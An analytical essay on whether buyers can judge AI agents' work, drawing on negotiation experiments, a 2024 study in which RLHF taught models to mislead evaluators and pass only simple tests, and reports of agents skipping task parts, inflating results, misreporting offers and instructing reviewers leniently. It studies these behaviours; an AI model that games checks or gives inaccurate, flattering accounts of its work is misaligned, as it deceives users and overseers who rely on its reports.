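Careful records wouldn't help most people much in detecting a weaker agent. Across the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and the Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. The p-value of 0.011 implies that this difference varied from item to item with a standard deviation of about $9. If someone could sell five such items through each model, chance could easily move the average difference by $8 either way, enough to hide a $3.64 gain. They would need about 50 items to have a good chance of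 detecting the gap. A household selling a bicycle couldn't make that comparison, though a firm that orders the same goods every week could do it by alternating between two agents.

A buyer's verdict can therefore also fail because the buyer doesn't notice that a product is worse. The earlier model of the verdict leaves this out because it counts quality in full. A simple correction is to add a visible share, v, the share of a difference in quality that buyers can see. A product that is worse by d points then loses only v × d in the buyer's eyes, and it wins when (1 − k)s is greater than v × d, where k is again the check share and s is sway.

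In the earlier example, with a check share of 0.75, the worse product needed sway of more than 12 to win. If buyers see only a third of the difference in quality, the worse product needs more than 4. If they see none of it, any sway is enough, so even a mild habit of flattery could decide which product people keep.

If AI didn't sway its buyers and they couldn't see a difference between agents, they would choose on price or convenience. An AI company could give customers a smaller, cheaper model and see little change in their ratings. It would also have less reason to spend money making its agents better negotiators.

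Project Deal compared two models at one point in time, so it doesn't show that this problem grows as AI improves. It also doesn't show that Haiku users would have been better off without an agent. In all, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but everyone had Opus in at least two markets, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would value a service that ran only on Haiku.

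The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues for small sums. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Strangers with more money at stake might exploit a weak agent more, but they might also watch their own agent more closely.

### When buyers have agents of their own

Optimists expect AI to protect buyers as well as sellers. A buyer who can't judge a supplier's offer can send an agent to negotiate, and the agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed. *PieArena* (2026) supports part of this argument. It tested language models on business-school negotiation cases, collected 167 sessions between people at an elite business school, and found that leading models negotiated at the level of MBA students, a level few shoppers reach.

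But the seller can use an agent too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Only the selling agent knew the wholesale cost. To measure the effect of a gap in negotiating ability, the researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, with three weaker models and compared the prices with those reached by two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

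| Purchasing agent | Selling agent | Discount from list price | Compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | Purchaser pays 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | Purchaser pays 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | Purchaser pays 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | Seller receives 14.1% less |
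| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | Seller receives 7.6% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | Seller receives 6.9% less |

An agent gives full protection only if it is about as strong as the one it faces. A weaker agent can still be better than paying the list price, since the weak purchasing agents got between half and five-sixths of the strong one's discount. On a $30,000 car, an extra 2% is $600, which is a lot of money but hard to notice if the agent reports that it got a discount.

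In these tests, the seller's choice of model also mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. That is bad for ordinary shoppers, who are usually buyers. In Project Deal, however, a better model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers, so the imbalance may depend on the models or on how much the seller knows about costs.

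The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones also differ. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) simulated bargaining between a supplier and a customer who knew more about demand. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company bargained, swapping their roles shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. But general capability didn't reliably predict bargaining performance across companies. The leading Qwen model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models. A buyer who picks an agent by its general reputation could therefore pick a poor negotiator.

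A strong agent can also keep its user from being fooled in purchases that involve no haggling. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. The result supports the optimists if most people can afford the best agent, and the pessimists otherwise.

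Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference to the negotiations than the instructions did.

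Liang and Xu got a very different result. The split of the gains between the two sides depended most on how patient the researchers told an agent to be. One likely reason is that patience changes an agent's bargaining strategy, while a request to be tough may change little more than its tone. A weaker agent with the right patience setting could then compete with a stronger one. But the best setting varied with the model and which side it was on, so the user would have to know which to choose or trust someone else to choose.

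### Judging one's own agent

A buyer who uses an agent no longer has to judge the seller's offer but does have to judge the agent. Some failures are easy to see. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that shopping agents tested by the payments company Visa failed almost half the time. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone despite its user's $500 budget. The user would see the overspending on the bill, and a payment system could block the purchase automatically.

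A slightly worse price leaves no such evidence. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with suppliers. The best negotiator, Claude Opus 4.7, got 81% of the possible discount, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, got 60%. If a supplier asked $150 and could go down to $100, the best would pay about $109 and the worst $120. But every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. An owner who checked only whether the agent closed its deals would see almost no difference between the best and the worst.

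*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent could consult a user, who had to approve the deal. An active user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, so its disadvantage there might have been smaller if people had been able to step in. Users who only sent neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

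With a user present, however, agents misbehaved towards that user in 14.3% of games. They misreported offers, claimed to have taken steps they hadn't, or invented deadlines. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. This misbehaviour didn't correlate with the payout, so a user who judged the agent by its results couldn't detect it. Another AI played the user in these tests, and real people may ask harder questions or fewer of them. But a user who sees only their own conversation with the agent, as in this experiment, has no record to check its report against.

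The buyer could ask another AI to judge the agent's work. *Diagon* (2026) offers some evidence of how well this might work, from a simulated market in which AI agents paid other AI agents to do tasks and decided how much the finished work deserved. The market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as having each agent do its own work. The paying agents easily recognised excellent work and obvious failures. But for work that scored above zero and below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. They also underpaid 14% of the work that was good enough. Selling a bicycle for $38 is neither excellent work nor an obvious failure, so an AI may well have as much trouble judging the sale as the bicycle's owner did.

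## Work that can be checked and work that cannot

When an agent sells a used bicycle, the owner sees only the price and can't run the sale again with a better agent. Someone who buys a program can run it and see what happens. The checkability reply depends on this difference. If AI improves mainly at work whose results buyers can easily test, a growing share of what they pay for will be work in which a confident manner matters little.

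A 2024 experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The researchers trained models to win people's approval, then repeated the training with a reward for being right.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training that rewards replies people are likely to approve of. OpenAI's reward for users' thumbs-ups is the same kind of training. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct.

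In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge it. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a much larger set, averaging 34 tests per puzzle. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

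The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward imitated people's judgments of earlier arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the researchers first watched people check the code, who wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the set.

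| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Evaluators in the middle row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss between two options. On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless.

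The original question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. In one example, the original and trained models both wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators easily found its error because the code was clearly laid out.

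Wen and colleagues then kept the training method but rewarded the model only for a correct answer, or for a program that passed every test in the set. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The arguments for the correct answers weren't very convincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

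The full check therefore produced better work, as optimists expect, but people who had only a few minutes gave the better model little credit for it. A seller choosing between the two versions by customer approval would probably have kept the misleading one. A check protects buyers only if the developer trains on it or the buyer uses it before deciding.

The researchers used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and didn't compare weaker models with stronger ones. Their results show that training for approval can make models better at swaying people without improving their answers, but not that more capable models sway people more. Evaluators might also have done much better with an hour, though many customers spend less than three minutes on a reply before rating it.

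### Proofs and stopwatches

Formal proof checking is the clearest case of work that a buyer can test without understanding it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step of a mathematical argument in an exact notation, and a small program accepts or rejects it. Long explanations and a confident tone do not affect the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but reading a short statement is far easier than following a long proof.

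AI has become much better at mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-open problems. On the same page, OpenAI invites customers to delegate tasks to the model with more confidence and to trust its judgment. Those tasks include a great deal of work that no proof checker can verify, such as interpreting a lease, and a mathematics score is weak evidence of how well the model does such work.

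Some work outside mathematics can be checked by timing it. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. In Project Deal, people barely noticed that they had the weaker agent, but a firm that paid for the weaker model for this task could have seen the difference by timing the script.

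Even when work is easy to check, AI may not be good at it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index of AI ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's own agents succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

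Wei's proposal that verifiable tasks are easier to train for can't explain these differences alone, because all of this work is fairly easy to verify. The failures barely weaken the checkability reply, though, because the customer usually finds out when code doesn't run or runs too slowly.

### What a passing test leaves out

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 5% of its possible inputs. If a buyer picks inputs at random, five tests will all pass 77% of the time, and 34 tests will all pass 17% of the time. The buyer would need about 90 tests to have a 99% chance of finding the fault.

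Those figures assume the program was not shaped by the tests people usually choose. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on the two simplest tests produced wrong programs that also passed the tests evaluators wrote later. Similarly, Lorica's database agent worked out a pattern in the test values instead of storing data. Adding more tests of the same predictable kind would help much less than the calculation suggests.

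A test can also be sound and still miss what the customer asked for. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay about one researcher's experience, describes a request to Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could run other jobs while waiting for one to finish. The user also wanted to be able to interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or test anything.

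The existing tests checked only that nothing was broken, and they passed because the code they ran had not changed. They did not check whether the model had done the conversion the user wanted. In its report, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It acknowledged the missing conversion only when the user asked directly. After the user told it to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the work without saying so.

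Software has other qualities that a buyer learns about slowly, such as whether it is secure and whether another programmer can change it. The less readable programs in the 2024 experiment would have cost their owner more to maintain even if they had worked. Software is therefore partly a credence good, and a seller can improve the qualities a buyer can check while neglecting the rest.

Professional tests have faults too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's latest reviews covered eight benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A customer who relies on a benchmark score is trusting whoever built the benchmark, and these reviews suggest that this trust is sometimes misplaced.

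### Agents that overstate their work

Redwood's complaint covers more than one programming job. Its researcher found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often claimed to have finished large tasks after skipping parts, usually trickier ones whose absence wasn't obvious. Their reports listed completed work at length and played down the problems. Redwood Research judges that AI is getting better at making its work look good faster than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard. This judgment is very close to the pessimists' argument and comes from someone who uses these systems daily.

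It is also one user's impression, with no count of successes and failures. The researcher gave the models unusually difficult projects and let them work unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problem more common. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5 did. It also cheated more, but the researcher had started giving it tasks that were easier to cheat on, so the two models are hard to compare on cheating.

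Later tests by other groups found similar behaviour in newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each had 3,000 hours on the processors used to train AI to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had invented but the models had never seen. After the researchers adjusted for training time, GPT-5.6 achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

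Both models reported better results than their work justified. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their recorded reasoning includes statements that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 left them out of its report. The task had a clear numerical score, but each model produced its own. A measurable result can be checked only if someone else can produce the measurement. Owen and Bye conclude that the need to check everything reduces the value of using AI for research.

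Overstatement was even more common in a test on scientific papers. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories suggested follow-ups to their own research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

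In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the AI system GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times against a detailed list of requirements. The requirements included whether the reported values matched recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. This supports the optimists' claim that buyers can use AI to check AI, at least when the agent hands over its files with its report.

Redwood had worse results with AI reviewers, which often believed a misleading report, occasionally even when the researcher had told them to look for the kind of cheating that had taken place. Projects that involved cheating achieved less but looked better to reviewers. Agents that appointed their own reviewers sometimes gave them lenient instructions. Instructions and extra checks designed for the particular problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another, and designing them took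 human judgment.

In other tests, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues told agents to get AI reviews of the papers they were writing (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Over dozens of rounds, no AI review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and continued with the same unpromising research.

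One likely reason for the different results is what the reviewers could see and what they were looking for. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) supports this explanation. It concluded that an automated reviewer of finished papers couldn't be trusted on its own, while a review that included the underlying files exposed three kinds of failure. A reviewer who reads only the report relies on evidence that the agent controls. Raw records are harder for the agent to embellish, particularly if its working environment saves them automatically.

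Records are less useful for finding omissions. If the café owner's assistant had to cite a clause for every statement in its summary, a second system could catch an invented obligation. But there would be no citation for the roof clause that the summary left out, so the reviewer would have to read the whole lease to find it.

The easiest defence in Redwood's account is to ask the model whether it completed the full instructions. When the researcher did this, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Any buyer can ask the same question, and it would have exposed the unfinished software conversion. Asking won't help when the model is mistaken about what it achieved, which Redwood says often happens on very hard tasks after one agent relies on another's misleading report.

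### Two readings of the gap

Kapoor and colleagues based their remark about a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks partly on research into AI-written papers. For that research, Kirgis and colleagues took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in nearly all the same ways.

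Two projects can show that a gap exists, but only measurements at different times can show that it is growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also took part in the research they cite. The original authors knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues considered the papers unambiguously poor.

Epoch AI has measured open-ended work twice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models in October on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on work involving judgment. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt.

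In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The two rounds confirm that the gap exists, but they were only weeks apart, so they can't show whether it is growing.

The six models included the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI ability. A firm that chose either for its high score could still have received work that its staff would have to correct.

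AI is weak at open-ended work, but optimists can argue that this limits its power to sway people about such work, because poor work often looks poor. The experts who rejected the two research papers complained that the writing was dense and that they couldn't tell what mattered. Fable 5.1 crammed so much into one of Epoch's graphics that it no longer communicated clearly. Customers can notice such flaws without an independent test.

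Pessimists can point to failures that look like successes. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the length limit for their replies so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report might have mistaken this for an interesting discovery. Hong and colleagues recognised the mistake, probably because running such experiments is their job.

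The 2024 experiment counts against the simplest form of the optimists' reading. Those small models were often wrong about the passages and barely improved, but they became much better at convincing people who had the passages in front of them. A system can therefore be persuasive about a task it does badly. The experts in the 2026 tests had spent months on the same question or did the same work for a living. Few customers have that advantage, and many pay for AI because they lack that knowledge.

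So the optimists' reading holds best for expert buyers and for visibly bad work. Other buyers are probably most at risk when work looks professional but contains faults that take effort to find. AI buyers in the *Diagon* market had the same difficulty with mediocre work. If a model goes from meeting 65% of requirements to meeting, say, 85%, its user gets better work on average, but the remaining faults may be harder to notice. Exposure could therefore rise for a while as AI improves at open-ended work, then fall once serious faults become rare.

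Public demonstrations don't help buyers much with this kind of work either. A survey in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that almost every published test of AI on long, realistic tasks lacked at least one basic safeguard, such as a record of how much people had helped or logs that outsiders could inspect. Customers may therefore be unable to tell how much an impressive demonstration depended on human help.

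### How much paid work buyers can check

The data allow only a rough estimate of how much paid AI work is checkable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, list eleven fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most:

- **Tests or simulations catch many faults quickly:** software engineering, chip design, hardware design and cybersecurity.
- **Results are measurable but slow, costly or noisy:** biology, materials science and quantitative trading.
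- **Quality depends largely on expert judgment:** law, finance and AI alignment.
- **A mixture:** AI research aimed at improving AI itself.

The grouping is approximate, and every field contains some work of each kind. A security test, for instance, can prove that an attack works but can't prove that a system has no weaknesses. The number of fields in each group also doesn't show where customers spend their money. Kan and colleagues left out areas such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the fields where the best models are most valuable, not the whole economy.

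To see how much the spending matters, suppose tests that are easy to run cover 70% of what buyers care about in technical work and 20% in everything else. These percentages are invented.

| Technical work as a share of spending | Share of quality that cheap tests cover |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 55% |

In the middle row, perfect tests for technical work would raise the checked share only to 60%, leaving 40% unchecked. If sway doubled, buyers would have to cut the unchecked share from 55% to about 28% to offset it. The rest of that cut would have to come from better checks on work such as advice, writing and research. Growth in technical work would also help, as long as buyers didn't spend more on the other kinds at the same time.

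Sellers have commercial reasons to fix some of these problems, because an agent that abandons its work annoys customers. In April, Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year. That estimate was for tasks as hard, relative to the models' abilities, as those in the essay. It gave a 45% chance that the behaviour would almost disappear. But it thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. It also doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix the faults that are hardest to measure.

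Most kinds of work can be checked with enough time or money. The correct answers in the 2024 reading task came from people who had no time limit, so the evaluators mainly lacked time. Suppose a lawyer charges $600 to review a lease, and a missed clause about the roof would cost the café owner $20,000. Hiring the lawyer is worth it if there is more than a 3% chance that the assistant missed the clause and the lawyer would find it. But the owner cannot estimate that chance from a single tidy summary.

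A large firm can estimate the quality of the contract reviews it buys by auditing a sample. If it orders 200 reviews a year and 10% contain a serious omission, a careful audit of 20 chosen at random has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one bad review. At $600 per review, the audit would cost $12,000, and the firm could use the results to estimate the quality of all 200. A café owner who signs one lease in several years has too few reviews to sample, so the cheapest evidence available is what the review service's other customers say.

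## Portable air conditioners and the limits of reviews

Other customers can warn a buyer only about faults they have noticed. In 2022, two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, argued about whether buyers of portable air conditioners were missing a serious fault. Wentworth thought that markets leave a fault in place when buyers don't see it, and that the same would happen with AI. Christiano was more optimistic, even though his essay is the origin of the argument about buyers.

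### One hose or two

In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth describes searching Amazon for an air conditioner and sorting the results by customer rating. The top-rated new one had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. It was designed to stand inside the room, with a single hose leading to the window.

An air conditioner moves heat from one stream of air to another. A portable unit with two hoses draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it back out through the other. It cools the room air in a separate stream. A single-hose unit uses room air for both streams. It cools one and returns it to the room, and heats the other and blows it out of the window. Outdoor air seeps in through gaps in the building to replace the air blown out. On a hot day, this warm air offsets some of the cooling, but the unit still cools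 the room because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that comes in.

Owners feel the unit's cold air. They may notice that the rest of the house is hot, but they have little reason to blame the air conditioner. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the incoming air, even among the one-star ones. He argued that buyers who understood the problem would gladly pay for a second hose. He later priced the hose at no more than $20 for a unit costing $300 to $500.

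Another of his examples was business software. Drawing on his experience in that industry, he wrote that a product's success depends mostly on how good it looks to the managers who decide whether to buy it. The business software market resembles the AI market more than the air conditioner market does, but he gave no data for his claim.

### How much cooling a single hose loses

Christiano replied that single-hose units lose about 25% to 30% of their cooling, and that many people would accept this for a unit that is easier to set up. In a comment under *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth's plan for a test, he explained how he had estimated the loss:

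share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature)

The top line is the heat that incoming air brings into the room, and the bottom line is the heat that the same amount of exhaust air carries out. If it is 90°F (32°C) outdoors and 80°F (27°C) indoors, and the exhaust is at 130°F (54°C), the loss is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If it is 100°F outdoors and 70°F indoors, with the exhaust still at 130°F, the loss rises to 50%.

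Christiano also cited two expert sources. The US Department of Energy's efficiency rating for portable units accounts for the incoming air, and the review site Wirecutter had compared the same unit with one hose and with two and found little difference.

Both sources were weaker than they looked. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit, close to where the cold air comes out. The official rating is a weighted average of two tests, with 80% of the weight on a test at 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors and 20% on a test at 95°F outdoors. With the exhaust at 130°F, Christiano's formula gives losses of 6% and 30% in these tests, for a weighted average of about 11%. A buyer who relied on the rating would therefore expect a much smaller loss than the unit has on a hot day. Christiano agreed that the rating was too generous to single-hose units, though by less than a factor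 of two.

He also thought buyers overlooked much less than the full loss. They judge an air conditioner by how cool the room feels, which already reflects the warm air coming in, and they care less about the other rooms. He estimated the part they overlook at around 10%. However, an owner who has never used a second hose can't know how much cooler the room could have been.

### A test in a bedroom

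Wentworth owned a single-hose unit with two separate air intakes, so he could attach a second hose made of cardboard. In *Preregistration*, he predicted with about 90% confidence that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%, and he thought it would probably double the difference. Christiano expected an increase of 33% to 43%.

Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that the second hose increased the difference by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

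The reason is that the bedroom was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors in a control test with the unit switched off. Wentworth's planned measure included this difference in the results for both one hose and two, so doubling the unit's own contribution would have changed the total only modestly. He therefore compared the indoor temperatures with the temperature in the control test, and found that the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two.

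A commenter pointed out that the control test took place in the evening, when it was 82°F outdoors, compared with 85°F to 88°F for most of the testing. To allow for this, the commenter subtracted the 13.1°F difference in the control test from those in the other tests.

| Method | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned measure, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Planned measure, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
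| Wentworth's later analysis, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
| Commenter's correction, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Commenter's correction, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

The best method depends on what was keeping the bedroom cool. If its temperature closely followed the outdoor temperature, the cooler evening would have lowered the control reading, and the commenter's correction is right. If the walls and neighbouring rooms mattered more, the evening made little difference, and Wentworth's figure is closer. The data don't show which was the case. Another commenter noted that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, whereas Wentworth mostly fitted his tests around his meetings.

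The exhaust was also much cooler than Christiano had assumed, at 98°F to 100°F with one hose. At 85°F outdoors and 66°F indoors, his formula gives a loss of 58% for an exhaust of 99°F and 30% for an exhaust of 130°F. A 58% loss would mean that two hoses cool more than twice as well as one, which agrees with Wentworth's later analysis.

Christiano still kept his original estimate at first. Houses always leak some air, so the unit draws in less extra air than it blows out, and he thought this roughly halved the loss. He had overlooked this effect before, and it happened to cancel his error about the exhaust. After considering humidity, he raised his estimate to 35–40%.

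Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the results. His main lesson was that a measure chosen in advance often fails to capture what it was meant to, especially on the first attempt. A firm testing an AI product could also choose a measure that fails in this way. If contract disputes fall after the firm buys an AI reviewer, it still needs to know how many it would have had without one.

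### Cheap and cool enough

Some commenters thought buyers were getting what they wanted. One, who had designed consumer products, pointed out that the single-hose unit had brought the room down to about 66°F on a hot day. Companies also sell two-hose units, so anyone who wants one can buy it. A second hose may require a larger box and a second fan, and it takes up more of the window. Another commenter had knowingly bought a single-hose unit because it was cheaper and would be easier to move every day.

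A third commenter found that only 3 of 694 labelled models at the Dutch retailer bol.com had two hoses. The commenter saw this as a sign that the market was meeting people's needs, since a Dutch household may need cooling on only a few days a year. But sales would look the same if buyers didn't know what a second hose does, so they can't show which side is right.

Wentworth's test doesn't show that one hose is good enough either. The bedroom was about 69°F with the unit off, so it hardly needed cooling. A commenter who had worked on federal efficiency rules estimated that a second hose would add about 15% to the price of a cheap unit and 25% to its cooling. On those figures, a two-hose unit provides about 9% more cooling per dollar, so even buyers who don't care about electricity bills might do better with a smaller two-hose unit. This comparison leaves out the convenience of a single hose,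 which some buyers value.

The dispute therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Wentworth's. Buyers can be happy with a product without understanding an important fault in it, but it is unclear how many would pay to fix this one. Wentworth called the example cherry-picked and said that even if he was right, it would be only weak evidence about markets in general.

### Easier to check than to make

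Two years later, Wentworth made a much broader claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he picked any object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and he would have paid to avoid. Because he hadn't noticed them when he bought it, the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He thought that he and Christiano disagreed about AI mainly because Christiano believed it was generally easy to verify whether a solution was good. People could safely delegate difficult work to AI if Christiano was right, but otherwise the work would have hidden faults like those Wentworth described.

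Several commenters replied that he had misunderstood Christiano, whose claim was that checking is easier than making. One said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Another said that Christiano considered it hard to verify whether a job applicant would be good at the work. A third argued that anyone with enough time and money could find ways to improve a product, but that buyers have little of either to spend on each purchase and can still benefit from an imperfect product. This commenter had looked closely at popular products and found that most of the surprises were good.

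Wentworth gave a harder example, in which a customer pays a contractor to write part of an app. To prove that the code does what the customer wants, someone first has to state what that is in an exact notation, which can take as much work as writing the code. Many customers don't understand what they want well enough to do this.

Both sides can be right, since the café owner could check a lease more easily than draft one but could do neither well. For buyers, what matters is whether they can afford a check that would find the fault. Neither side measured this, and Wentworth acknowledged that testing his claim would require costly research into many products.

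### Why a seller might keep a promise

Buyers who can't check a product may still be able to rely on the seller's fear of losing their business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when that fear is enough to keep a seller honest without the courts. In the paper's model, a seller who delivers poor quality at the price of good quality makes an extra profit once. By the next period every buyer has heard about it, and the seller loses all future sales at that price.

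The threat of losing future sales works only if those sales are profitable. If competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing extra by staying in business and would do better by cheating. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, so that a seller who cheats stands to lose future profits.

Suppose a service costs $10 a year to provide well and $7 to provide badly, and the interest rate is 5%. An honest seller earns a premium, the price minus $10, every year. Those earnings are worth 20 times the premium today. A cheating seller earns the premium plus $3 for one year. If both sell to the same number of customers, honesty is more profitable than cheating when the premium is more than 15 cents.

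Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers find out about poor quality by their next purchase. If buyers take n years to find out, the premium in this example has to exceed $3 × (1.05ⁿ − 1).

| When buyers discover poor quality | Premium needed to keep the seller honest |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | $0.15 |
| After 6 years | $1.02 |
| After 20 years | $4.96 |
| Never | No premium is enough |

If buyers never find out they were cheated, a higher price only makes cheating more profitable. This is the problem with credence goods such as the lease review. Klein and Leffler also note that the premium has to be higher when news of cheating spreads imperfectly, new buyers haven't heard it, or people forget it.

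This matters even if sellers of single-hose air conditioners aren't cheating anyone. A manufacturer that adds a second hose pays for it immediately, but gains customers only if they can tell that their rooms are cooler or learn it from someone else.

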